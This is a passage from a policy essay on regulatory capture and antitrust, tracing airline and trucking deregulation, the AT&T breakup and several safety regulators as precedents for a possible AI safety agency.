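Keeler (1972), in *Airline Regulation and Market Performance*, estimated what fares outside California would have been without the board. He modeled the cost of serving a route efficiently, and the model's predictions came within about 3% of actual fares on the few California routes available for testing. On 30 major routes that the board regulated, fares in 1968 were 20 to 95% above his estimates, and the gap tended to widen with distance. Congress's auditors, the GAO, checked and modified his work and extended it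 to the whole country. Their report, *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, put fares between 1969 and 1974 at 22 to 52% above the estimates, depending on the year, and the cost to passengers at $1.4 to $1.8 billion a year.

California also regulated intrastate airlines, however. The state already had power over fares when it gained power over entry in September 1965 (La Mond, 1976, *An Evaluation of Intrastate Airline Regulation in California*). Borenstein and Rose say that it exercised little control over fares in the early years, so Levine's first comparison is between heavy and light regulation.

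Despite these fares, the trunk carriers earned an average of only 3% on equity in the first half of the 1970s. Since they couldn't compete on price, they competed on service. Breyer remembered a pub in the back of one airline's planes and a "great sandwich war". The most expensive form of competition was adding flights, which the law did not let the board restrict. In the early 1970s the average share of seats filled dropped below 50%, whereas airlines inside California had filled 71% of theirs in the early 1960s. If a flight costs $7,000 to operate, each passenger has to pay $140 to cover it when 50 people are on board, but only $100 when there are 70. When the board raised fares to help the airlines, they added more flights, and their costs rose instead of their profits.

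The board therefore protected its industry from newcomers and discounts without making it especially profitable. Passengers paid higher fares, but much of the extra money was spent on flying empty seats. Some of it also seems to have gone to airline workers, since most estimates suggest that regulation raised their wages by a modest 10 to 15%.

### How the board lost its powers

In early 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the board, with Breyer as special counsel. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, new board guidelines that would have ended cheap charter flights across the Atlantic prompted the hearings. Breyer had also attended a meeting where the secretary of transportation encouraged airlines to raise prices, while President Ford was trying to bring inflation down. Freddie Laker, a British tour operator, testified that he could make money flying people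 to England for about half the going fare, but regulators would not let him.

The first witness was Lou Engman, then chairman of the FTC. He said business travellers liked having an empty seat beside them for a briefcase, and wondered whether they would still like it if they knew they were paying full fare for the briefcase. Although Engman was an antitrust enforcer, he was there to give evidence rather than to sue anyone.

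Levine expected little to come of all this, even though Ford had sent Congress a bill. He thought that airlines, aircraft makers, regulators and congressmen had too much at stake, and that consumers had come to believe regulation protected them. But reform came within three years. Under John Robson, the board began approving discount fares in 1976. GAO reported that by 1977 the board had concluded that the existing form of regulation no longer served the public interest. Kahn became chairman that year and went further. He recalled that the main defenders of regulation were the airlines and their unions, but the airlines' opposition splintered, and in October 1978 President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act. The act phased out control of routes and fares and then the board itself, and left safety regulation to the Federal Aviation Administration.

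### Fares and competition after 1978

Borenstein and Rose show that the average price of flying a mile, after inflation, fell by 2.1% a year in the decade before 1978 and by 2.0% a year in the decade after. The act was not a very well controlled experiment, although in its testimony to a House antitrust subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics calls it "the closest thing economics has to a controlled experiment" in the airline industry.

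Borenstein and Rose also compare fares in 2011 with those that the board's old formula would have produced. Actual fares were 26% lower, which implies that consumers gained about $31 billion that year. However, the formula assumes that planes fly 55% full, and by 2011 they were 83% full. Adjusting for this eliminates the gain. The adjustment is probably too large, because it assumes that regulated airlines would have filled their planes just as well, even though fixed fares were a large part of the reason they flew half empty. They still think deregulation has likely lowered average fares, though nobody can say precisely by how much.

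Deregulation's effect on entry is much clearer. By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 existing ones, but most of the new airlines soon failed or sold out to a competitor. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares, so that two equal firms give 0.5 and four give 0.25. On the average route, this index fell from about 0.55 in 1980 to 0.41 in 1986. It then rose through most of the 1990s, and averaged about 0.46 between 2008 and 2011.

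World Airways got to compete once Congress removed the government's barriers to entry, but the largest airlines built barriers of their own. According to The American Prospect's *Confessions of an Airline Deregulator* (1992), World could fly a DC-10 between Newark and Los Angeles for up to 20% less than American or United, but by 1992 it was "long gone". The article attributes this to the marketing advantages of size. For example, a frequent-flyer scheme is worth more to a traveller if the airline goes almost everywhere. Large airlines also built hubs, where they routed most of their passengers and faced few rivals. A Transportation Department study, cited in the Cato Institute's *Competition without Apology*, found in 1990 that passengers at the eight most concentrated hubs paid about 19% more than the national average.

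### Two mergers in 1986

After the board closed, the Transportation Department decided whether airlines could merge. In 1986 TWA sought to acquire Ozark, which also had a hub at St Louis, and Northwest sought to acquire Republic, which also had a hub at Minneapolis–St Paul. The Justice Department objected to both mergers, but the Transportation Department approved them. These cases allow a direct comparison of a regulator and an antitrust enforcer because both reviewed the same deals.

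Werden, Joskow and Johnson, in *The effects of mergers on price and output*, estimated that the Northwest merger raised fares on routes from Minneapolis–St Paul by 5.6% and significantly reduced service. The TWA merger raised fares from St Louis by only 1.5%, according to the summary in Gayle and Le (2015), but it reduced service there by far more than it raised fares. The Justice Department was therefore right about Northwest, and right about TWA mainly if one counts lost flights as well as higher prices.

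This does not prove that the airlines had captured the Transportation Department. Borenstein and Rose point out that antitrust policy in general was lax in the mid-1980s, when many people believed that the threat of new entry alone would hold prices down. An official who sincerely held that theory would have approved both deals. Transport regulators had also favoured large airlines before. Time's *Public Policy* reported in the early 1960s that the board's chairman, Alan Boyd, wanted struggling airlines to merge because only a big company could keep buying jets at $5 million or more apiece.

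The Justice Department later took over reviewing airline mergers. By 1990 policy was stricter, and most airlines that proposed a merger after that either were in deep financial trouble or gave up when antitrust enforcers threatened to oppose them. But from 2008 the department allowed a series of very large mergers, starting with Delta and Northwest, then United and Continental. Gifford and Kudrle think these look very questionable under the department's own guidelines. So antitrust enforcers were not reliably tougher than the transport regulator. Their second opinion in 1986 was useful, but it stopped neither merger.

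### Trucking licences worth half a million dollars

The ICC began in 1887 as a railway regulator. By the 1930s the railways were losing business to trucks, and Moore writes in *Trucking Deregulation* that the railways lobbied especially persistently for the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, which put trucking under the ICC. Stigler found that the railways had already gained from state limits on truck weights. Kahn adds that the truckers' own trade association and their union, the Teamsters, also wanted the law.

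A company already in trucking could obtain a certificate by documenting its past service. Any other company had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its proposed service. Rose (1988), in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, reports that the ICC typically rejected applicants who would harm existing truckers, for instance by lowering their profits.

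Competing truckers also set common rates through associations called rate bureaus. The ICC did little to check these rates and strongly discouraged companies from setting their own. Setting rates together would normally be price fixing under the Sherman Act, but the Reed-Bulwinkle Act of 1948 exempted the bureaus from antitrust law. Trucking thus had what supporters of an antitrust backstop warn against, an agency that controlled entry with no antitrust enforcement behind it.

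The prices truckers paid each other for certificates show how much protection from competition was worth. If a certificate lets a trucker earn $50,000 a year more than competition would allow, and investors want a 10% return, a buyer will pay about $500,000 for it. Under free entry it would be worth almost nothing. In 1974 the truckers' own association called these operating rights the industry's "most important asset", according to the Cato Institute's *The Paradox of Regulated Trucking*, and valued them at 15 to 20% of the yearly revenue they produced. Rose cites samples in which the average price of a certificate fell from $500,000 in the mid-1970s to $15,000 in 1982, after reform. These prices are better evidence than comparisons of fares, because they don't depend on a guess about what would have happened without regulation.

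Investors also thought regulation had been profitable. *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose, 1985) found that trucking companies lost 8 to 19% of their value in response to announcements about deregulation. But *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (Rose, 1987) estimates that more than two-thirds of the excess profits had gone to unionised workers. Their wage premium over non-union drivers fell from 50% before reform to less than 30% afterwards, a loss of $950 million to $1.6 billion a year. The Teamsters therefore had as much reason as the companies to defend the ICC, and their members had many more votes.

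The railways had sought regulation but did poorly under it, which shows that an industry that helps create a regulator may not be the one that benefits. Their share of freight between cities fell from 61% in 1940 to 35% in 1978, and during the 1970s they earned less than 2% a year on their investment. The ICC controlled their prices too, and often kept them from closing unprofitable lines. By the end of the 1970s the railways were lobbying for their own deregulation while most regulated truckers fought theirs.

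Ying and Keeler (1991), in *Pricing in a Deregulated Environment*, estimate that the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 had cut trucking rates by 15 to 20% by 1983 and by 25 to 35% by 1985. Rates were already falling before the Act. Figures in Rose's 1988 paper show that large common carriers (truckers that serve the general public) charged almost 18% less per ton-mile, after inflation, in 1978 than in 1970. Ying and Keeler's estimate is more persuasive than a simple before-and-after comparison because they modelled costs and demand separately. Florida, which deregulated trucking within the state in 1980, provides a rough check. Rates there fell by 15% after adjusting for fuel prices and the kind of shipment. Nationally, the number of interstate trucking firms rose from 16,000 in 1975 to more than 33,000 in 1985.

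### Was it capture if Congress wanted it?

Congress created these controls partly to restrain competition. It told the CAB to promote civil aviation and prevent destructive competitive practices, and the board did both. One could argue that the board was therefore never captured, because it did the job Congress gave it. On this view, the airline record would be weak evidence about an AI safety agency, which would have a different job.

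If anyone captured airline regulation, it happened mostly in 1938, before the board had made any decisions. Levine says that the airlines lobbied for the law for a couple of years and that a lawyer for their trade association drafted it. This still counts as regulatory capture, which includes laws as well as agencies, but it suggests a different danger. The companies that help write an AI safety law may matter more than the ones that later lobby the agency.

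But the law does not explain everything the board did. According to GAO's summary, the statute also directed the board to encourage competition and promote efficient service at reasonable charges. It did not require the board to leave World Airways waiting for three years. Robson and Kahn loosened controls under the same statute their predecessors had used to tighten them, so the earlier boards had a choice. Trucking is less clear-cut because, although the ICC also began to ease entry before Congress changed the law, many in Congress thought it was exceeding its mandate. The Cato Institute's *Rail and Truck Reform* quotes Senator Howard Cannon warning the commissioners in 1979 that Congress "was mad as hell".

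The boards that kept newcomers out may also have meant well. People who had lived through the Depression had reason to fear ruinous competition, even if Levine thought the fear absurd for airlines, where a new sign on a plane and landing rights at a couple of airports could make "an instant airline". By about 1980 he had come to doubt that capture explained everything. His *Revisionism Revised?* suggests that bad regulation may sometimes be a mistake that a democracy can correct, rather than the inevitable result of pressure from organised interests.

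### Why antitrust played so small a part

Members of Congress, presidents and the agencies' own leaders ended these controls, rather than antitrust suits. Trucking is weak evidence about what antitrust can do, though, because Congress had exempted the rate bureaus from antitrust law in 1948. Without that exemption, a successful suit might have increased price competition considerably. There were thousands of trucking companies, and if they had been unable to agree on prices, many would have undercut one another even with newcomers shut out. The ICC's dislike of independent pricing would still have been an obstacle.

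Antitrust law could hardly have helped in airlines, because the board itself set the fares and kept World Airways waiting. The Sherman Act does not let a court issue an airline licence that a federal agency has lawfully withheld. If an AI agency excluded a developer in the same way, the developer would need a judge to review the decision under administrative law, or Congress to change the statute.

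Antitrust officials were useful mainly as informed critics. Engman testified against the board. Later, *Regulatory Reform and the Trucking Industry* (Breen, 1982), by an FTC economist, evaluated the 1980 trucking reform for a commission studying how truckers set rates. But criticism worked slowly, and the controls lasted 40 years for airlines and 45 for trucking.

The critics also depended on evidence from flights that the board did not control. The board tried several legal arguments for regulating flights within a single state, including in Hawaii. If it had won that power in California and Texas, Levine and Keeler would have had no cheaper flights to compare with the ones it regulated.

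## What did antitrust achieve in telephones that the regulator had not?

An antitrust suit broke up the dominant telephone company while a federal agency was still regulating it. In airlines and trucking, by contrast, Congress and the agencies themselves ended the controls.

By the 1970s, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) was the largest company in the world. Its Bell System consisted of 24 local telephone companies, a long-distance division called Long Lines, an equipment maker called Western Electric, and a research arm called Bell Laboratories, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated AT&T's interstate business, and state commissions regulated the rest. Local service was arguably a natural monopoly, since a second set of wires to every house would have been expensive. The case for a monopoly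 in telephones and long-distance calls was much weaker, but anyone who wanted to sell them had to connect to AT&T's local wires.

### The cup and the radio

AT&T's tariffs, the prices and conditions it filed with the FCC, forbade customers to attach anything "not furnished by the telephone company". The Hush-A-Phone company had been selling a cup that snapped onto the telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear. It had sold the cup since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. Hush-A-Phone complained to the FCC in December 1948, after AT&T told users and shops that the cup was forbidden.

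The FCC took seven years to decide. AT&T's only claim of physical harm was that callers using the clumsy cup might leave more telephones off the hook, which the FCC called "largely conjectural". But the FCC still sided with AT&T, because the cup made the speaker's voice fainter and less clear at the other end. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956). Judge Bazelon pointed out that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not object to. He also thought the procedure "inherently unfair", because AT&T could sell a device until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission to start.

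After the ruling, the FCC told AT&T to allow harmless devices, but AT&T's revised tariff of 1957 still banned equipment that linked the telephone network to another communications system, and the FCC let it take effect. The ban covered the Carterfone, a device that connected telephone calls to two-way radios. Thomas Carter, an inventor in Dallas, had sold about 3,500 of them by 1966.

Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the courts sent the technical questions to the FCC, which had the expertise, and kept the antitrust questions to decide later. The FCC's examiner found the Carterfone harmless but wanted to keep the general ban because he feared what other devices might do. The commissioners rejected the ban. Johnson (1968), writing for the FCC in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, explained that the tariff was unlawful because it barred "harmless as well as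 harmful devices". AT&T could still block equipment that did damage and could set reasonable technical standards. The FCC opened this market, but it took up the question after a private antitrust suit had raised it.

### Who should keep the network safe?

AT&T replaced its ban on outside equipment with a requirement that customers connect such equipment through a protective device rented from AT&T.

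Uncontrolled connection to the telephone network posed a real danger. The Computer Science and Engineering Board (1970) of the National Academy of Sciences advised the FCC that it "would be harmful". Faulty equipment could cause anything from a little noise on the line to a serious injury.

AT&T's devices were still a poor answer to it. At the later antitrust trial, Judge Harold Greene heard evidence that they were over-engineered, expensive and often late, and that AT&T required them for competitors' equipment but not for its own identical equipment. In *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, Greene (1981) compared AT&T's position to owning the only source of a raw material that its rivals needed. The evidence also suggested that AT&T had considered and rejected a certification scheme in 1968, and that in 1972 it was withholding support for one to "buy time" to reorganise.

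Under certification, a manufacturer shows that its equipment meets a published standard and then connects it directly. The FCC adopted such a scheme in October 1975, with 112 pages of procedures and specifications, as History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* recounts. State regulators challenged it, many of them fearing that local rates would rise if telephone companies lost equipment revenue. The courts upheld the scheme in 1977.

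The rules became known as Part 68, and they mainly require telephone companies to connect any equipment that complies. They guard against four harms: electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the network's equipment, faulty billing, and worse service for other people. They mostly don't regulate quality otherwise, so a customer can buy a poor telephone. The network kept working after manufacturers no longer needed AT&T's devices. At trial, AT&T couldn't prove that removing them had done any harm, as Greene noted in his second major opinion, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, in August 1982.

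Part 68 suggests that a real hazard can justify a standard without justifying the incumbent's control over who meets it. AT&T had set the technical standards, advised its local companies on what to buy, and sold them the equipment. The FCC took over the decision about who could connect. It still based its first rules largely on the telephone companies' internal standards, because few people outside those companies understood the network, according to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000).

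For AI, the equivalent would be a published safety test open to any developer and run by a body that doesn't sell models. Such a test would be harder to write because nobody can yet specify a dangerous model as precisely as telephone engineers could specify harmful equipment. They could measure voltage and signal power, and they knew how too much of either did damage.

Even in telephones the standard needed constant revision. The FCC often had to grant waivers for new technology, including early broadband over telephone lines, because formal rule changes took too long. In 2001 it moved the job of publishing technical criteria to an industry council sponsored by two trade associations (Federal Register, *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment*, 2001). That would have been risky in 1975, when AT&T dominated the industry. By 2001 many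 manufacturers were competing, and they could object if one company tried to write the criteria in its own favor.

### MCI and the long-distance market

In 1969 the FCC let a small company, Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), offer private lines between Chicago and St Louis. A business with offices in both cities could pay a flat monthly fee and avoid AT&T's long-distance charges. In 1971 the FCC opened private lines to other newcomers.

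AT&T still owned the local wires at each end. For several years it would connect a competitor's line to its own long-distance network only through switching equipment on the customer's premises. A St Louis business with no office in Chicago therefore couldn't use MCI as far as Chicago and AT&T from there to Bethesda, Maryland, and had to buy the whole route from AT&T. AT&T also refused some kinds of connection altogether until the FCC ordered it to provide them in 1974.

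That year MCI applied to sell something close to ordinary long-distance service, which it called Execunet. This time the FCC took AT&T's side and rejected the service, because it had authorised MCI to offer only private lines. A federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977, and in a second decision required AT&T to provide the connections. AT&T then filed a tariff that charged MCI three and a half times what it had been paying for essentially the same connections. They eventually settled on about one and a half times the old rate.

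The FCC's record looks different from the airline board's. The FCC favoured AT&T over Hush-A-Phone and Execunet, but ruled against it on the Carterfone, private lines and equipment registration. Some of those decisions are consistent with capture, but weakness probably explains the whole record better. Two former chiefs of the bureau that regulated AT&T testified that the FCC had never been able to enforce the law against the company effectively. One of them, Bernard Strassburg, had told equipment makers in March 1974, a few months after he retired, to look beyond regulation for a solution. Greene contrasted a poorly funded, poorly staffed agency with a company that had almost unlimited resources and held much of the information the agency needed.

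This broadens the case for a backstop, because a regulator can fail without being captured. An AI agency could have honest, independent staff and still be unable to check what a much richer company told it.

### The government's two suits

Antitrust enforcers are evidently subject to the same kinds of pressure as regulators. The Justice Department first sued AT&T in 1949, seeking to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company. According to AT&T's general counsel, Attorney General Herbert Brownell told him in 1953 that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". The secretary of defense sent Brownell a letter, written by AT&T, urging him to settle without a break-up. The FCC also told the Justice Department that it saw no need to separate Western Electric. The case ended in 1956 with AT&T intact, though the company had to license its patents and stay out of new businesses,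 including computers.

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, alleging monopolisation under section 2 of the Sherman Act. MCI had brought its own antitrust suit that year and pressed the government to act. AT&T argued that the FCC's oversight gave it implied immunity, meaning that regulation displaced antitrust law even though no statute said so. Judge Greene rejected this argument. He held that regulation displaces antitrust law only if Congress clearly intended it to, and he found no clear intention in this case.

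The trial began in January 1981. In September, after the government had presented its evidence, Greene refused to dismiss the case, noting testimony that the FCC "may realistically be incapable of effectively regulating" a company of AT&T's size and complexity. He put off the harder question of whether conduct that the FCC had tolerated could still violate the Sherman Act, and the case settled before he had to decide it. Requiring AT&T to connect competitors before the FCC had ruled might have undermined the agency, but excusing everything the FCC allowed would have given AT&T the immunity he had just refused.

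Greene also held that AT&T had mostly been entitled to oppose its competitors' applications at the FCC, even with arguments that were partly wrong. The government could therefore challenge how AT&T used its network, but very little of what it told the FCC. He made one exception, for AT&T's opposition to Datran, a rival data network. AT&T had told the FCC that Datran's plans were highly questionable, while describing them in internal documents as "carefully planned" and "well financed".

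Meanwhile the government nearly dropped the suit for political reasons. A task force of several Cabinet departments recommended that President Reagan end it, and the Defense Department warned that a break-up would endanger military communications. William Baxter, a former law professor who ran the antitrust division, decided to continue. The attorney general supported him, mainly to keep other departments out of Justice Department business.

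### Why Baxter wanted AT&T broken up

Baxter's reasoning starts from the idea that a monopolist that sells one necessary part of a product often has little to gain from monopolising the other parts. Suppose callers will pay $10 for a long-distance call. The local connection costs $1 to provide and the long-distance part costs $4. An unregulated local monopolist could charge $6 for the connection, let competing carriers sell the long-distance part at $4, and make $5 on every call. It could not earn more by driving those carriers out, because callers won't pay more than $10 in total.

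Price regulation changes this. If regulators limit the connection charge to $2, the monopolist makes only $1, and competition between carriers brings the price of the whole call down to $6. But if the monopolist can shut those carriers out and regulators do not control the long-distance price, it can charge $8 for the long-distance part and again make $5 in total. Because it controls the local wires, it can shut carriers out by delaying their connections, overcharging for them or demanding unnecessary equipment.

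A second problem arises when regulators let a company charge enough to cover its costs plus a set return. If the company records $50 million of its factory's costs as local service costs, local customers pay them. The company can then sell the factory's products for less than an equally efficient competitor can. Baxter was particularly worried that AT&T would use local revenue this way to support its equipment business. Economists call his general argument Baxter's law, or the Bell doctrine.

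Baxter's law depends on price control, so an agency that regulated only AI safety would not create this incentive. A developer that controlled something its competitors needed might still have other reasons to withhold it.

Under the settlement of January 1982, AT&T gave up its local companies and kept long distance, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories. It was also freed from the 1956 restrictions. Local companies that sold neither long-distance service nor equipment would have no reason to favour one supplier over another, and the settlement required them to offer every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price. Greene preferred this to a detailed list of prohibitions. The evidence suggested that whenever regulators or courts stopped one anticompetitive practice, AT&T had adopted another, and enforcing such a list would have required the courts to duplicate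 the FCC's bureau. He approved the settlement, with changes, in August 1982, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984.

### Prices and competition afterwards

By 2000 the FCC described a competitive equipment market, with many suppliers selling basic telephones at very low prices, and with new products such as modems. This was mostly due to the FCC's Part 68 rules, which were in force before the trial started. The break-up helped by ending the local companies' tie to Western Electric, but even Greene thought the government's evidence about their purchasing was "not extremely strong".

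Long-distance prices fell after 1984, but not entirely because of the break-up. Over the same years, the FCC moved part of the cost of the local wires from long-distance carriers to a monthly charge on customers' lines, which would have made long-distance calls cheaper even under a monopoly. Local bills rose, and customers reported being less satisfied with their service. AT&T had always maintained that long-distance profits kept local rates down. Government witnesses said that local service subsidized long-distance, and the settlement did not resolve the dispute.

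The antitrust suit changed AT&T's incentives. The FCC had repeatedly told AT&T to deal with competitors, but AT&T still gained by treating them badly. GAO (1981) reported that the FCC, with the courts' support, had allowed competition but needed better means of keeping it fair. Separating the local wires from the businesses that depended on them did more to keep competition fair than another order to AT&T was likely to do.

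The suit took seven years to reach a settlement and nine to produce a break-up. That is slow, although Hush-A-Phone had waited just as long for the FCC to rule on its cup-shaped telephone attachment. The settlement barred the new local companies from long distance, equipment manufacturing and several other businesses, and disputes over those limits kept returning to court. Silberman (1990), writing for the appeals court, called one appeal "yet another in a stream of disputes". Judge Greene had wanted to avoid creating a telephone regulator inside the judiciary, but supervising the settlement made him one to some extent.

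Judge Harold Greene supervised the AT&T consent decree until February 1996, when Congress replaced his supervision with the Telecommunications Act. The Act expressly preserved antitrust law, but the Supreme Court's *Trinko* decision later limited how much that helped competitors.

AT&T's 22 wholly owned local companies had become seven regional ones, and these soon began to merge. One of them, Southwestern Bell, bought two others, then bought AT&T for $16 billion in 2005 and took its name. Another, Bell Atlantic, became Verizon and bought MCI. The same companies again owned both local wires and long-distance service, but there were now at least two large owners and hundreds of smaller providers. Antitrust enforcers allowed these mergers but opposed AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile in 2011.

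## Are safety regulators captured in the same way as price regulators?

The airline board and the trucking commission are imperfect precedents for an AI safety agency because they mainly regulated prices, routes and entry. When Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, it kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and inspects airlines. Passengers who can compare fares for themselves still can't inspect an engine. A reader could therefore accept everything Stigler's followers say about the airline board and still expect a safety regulator to behave better.

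### Flying after 1978

Many people feared that once airlines competed on price, they would cut spending on maintenance and training. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviewed the evidence and found that large airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million flights in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before. Flying had been getting safer since the 1950s, so a better test is whether the improvement slowed. It did not appreciably, although accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the earlier trend. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, which would be unlikely if many airlines had neglected maintenance.

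Between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's risk of death per flight was higher on new jet airlines (about 1 in 870,000) than on established ones (roughly 1 in 12 million). But the figure for the new airlines is very uncertain, because only three of the 19 had a fatal accident, one each.

Cheaper flights also led some people to fly instead of driving, which is more dangerous. One estimate was that this saved 1,700 lives a year. Rose thought that implausibly large, but even a fifth of it would exceed the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any of the previous ten years. If cheaper flights did save lives this way, the old board's high fares had been causing road deaths for which nobody would have blamed an aviation regulator.

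Competition might still harm safety by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. She related each airline's accident rate to its operating margin in the previous year, controlling for flight length, the airline's experience and other conditions. A 7.6 percentage point higher margin was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate, for example 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, but the effect was larger when she compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management simply explains both profits and safety. The link was strongest for smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect for the largest.

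A later study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a different pattern. According to BYU News, accidents were less likely when an airline's results were far above or below its profit target. So it isn't clear that lower profits make an airline less safe. Since the FAA regulated safety throughout, the aviation record supports combining competition with a safety regulator, but provides little evidence about competition without one.

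### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft in detail, and the FAA would need a far larger staff to check everything itself. But people who depend on Boeing for their salaries may be too lenient with it.

In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft that dated from 1967. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle against the oncoming air. A faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

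The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, to write *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel concluded that the extent of delegation to a manufacturer "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is properly involved (quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*). But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, an automated flight control function, to assess Boeing's work independently. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project, and signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees authorized to act for the FAA.

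In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general similarly found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent enough. Both the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing aircraft model. An AI agency would face a similar problem whenever a developer updated a model the agency had already approved.

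The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) went further and blamed "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Their evidence of poor oversight is strong, but capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires that Boeing intended to weaken regulation and succeeded. The undue pressure the international panel described was on Boeing's own staff. With too few specialists, the FAA would have depended on Boeing even if nobody had lobbied it, much as the FCC had depended on AT&T.

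Whether or not its failure counts as capture, the FAA was too lax. It approved a dangerous plane from a large incumbent, and an antitrust suit would not have supplied the specialists it lacked. Publicity did not fix all of its weaknesses either. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, describes a later audit that found the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production inadequate too.

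### Gifts from the oil industry

The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, is a cruder example of capture. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. According to the blog post *Regulatory Capture*, a federal investigation found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from companies it regulated. The investigation also found falsified safety records and rubber-stamped inspection reports.

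This is more direct evidence of improper influence than the FAA inquiries produced, though it doesn't show that a particular gift led to the explosion. The Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones. Congress could abolish the airline board without replacing its control of fares and routes because competition could take over, but competition between oil companies could not replace the inspection of wells. Corrosive capture is therefore harder to remedy in a safety agency, because the public still needs somebody to do the agency's work.

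### Safety rules that favour large firms

Safety regulators can also give incumbents an advantage, even without the power to set prices. If a required safety device costs $1 million whatever the size of the factory, a large firm can spread the cost over more products than a small one. The large firm may profit from the requirement if it hurts rivals enough.

In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1985; published as a journal article in 1987) looked for this effect in the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They used data on American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978 and measured the burden of regulation by OSHA fines and spending on pollution control. They tested whether the effect of that burden on wages and profits depended on an industry's average workplace size, how many of its workers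 had union contracts, and how much of its employment was in the Northeast and Midwest.

For wages, the estimated effect of an extra unit of regulation was

−12.39 + 0.0345 × (employees per workplace) + 0.0917 × (% unionised) + 0.1526 × (% in the Frostbelt).

In an industry with average unionisation (44.3%) and an average Frostbelt share (42.9%), the last two terms add up to about 10.6. Regulation therefore seems to have lowered wages in such industries if the average workplace had fewer than about 52 employees, and raised them if it had more.

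The results for profits were much less favourable to large firms. Regulation reduced profits less where workplaces were larger, but this advantage stopped growing at about 205 employees. With the other two features at their averages, the estimated effect on profits was negative for the smallest, average and largest workplaces. Bartel and Thomas suggest that workers may have taken most of the gains as wages, or that their profit data were poor.

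"Predation" is therefore too strong a word for what they found about firm size. Their data are industry averages, so they could not track money moving from a small firm to a large competitor. Their definition of predation also requires harm to consumers as well as rivals, and they did not test whether cleaner air and safer factories were worth the cost.

Officials can add to the imbalance through how they write and enforce the rules. In an earlier study, Bartel and Thomas found that OSHA enforced its rules more intensively, per worker, against small and non-union firms, though the bias against small firms had basically disappeared by 1978. The EPA set tighter standards for new plants than for old ones, which is close to a barrier to entry.

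The most striking evidence about firm size comes from medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and since 1962 it has required proof that the drug works as well as proof that it is safe. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) estimated how FDA regulation affected drug research, using productivity trends in Britain to represent what would have happened without it. Small American companies suffered "devastating" losses in research productivity. The largest had only moderate losses, and apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales.

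Using Britain as a control is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that nothing else made the two countries diverge. Thomas's result also doesn't show that large companies wanted the rules, because firms can come to like a rule they never asked for. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that once the large textile firms had complied with OSHA's limits on cotton dust, they stopped pressing for changes. He presumed they had come to value the cost of compliance as an obstacle to newcomers.

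### An advantage nobody lobbied for

Stigler would have inferred from Thomas's finding that the large drug companies had captured the FDA, but the regulator's greater familiarity with established companies could explain it without capture. Carpenter (2004) shows how in *Protection without Capture*. He imagines a regulator that no company influences and that cares about its reputation for protecting the public. If it approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, a recall won't restore that reputation. Waiting lets it learn more from clinical trials, but patients who want the drug complain.

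The regulator approves a drug once its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold. The less certain it is of the estimate, the lower the danger must appear before it stops waiting. Its uncertainty after *t* years of review is

1 / [1/(*s* + *v*) + *t*/σ²],

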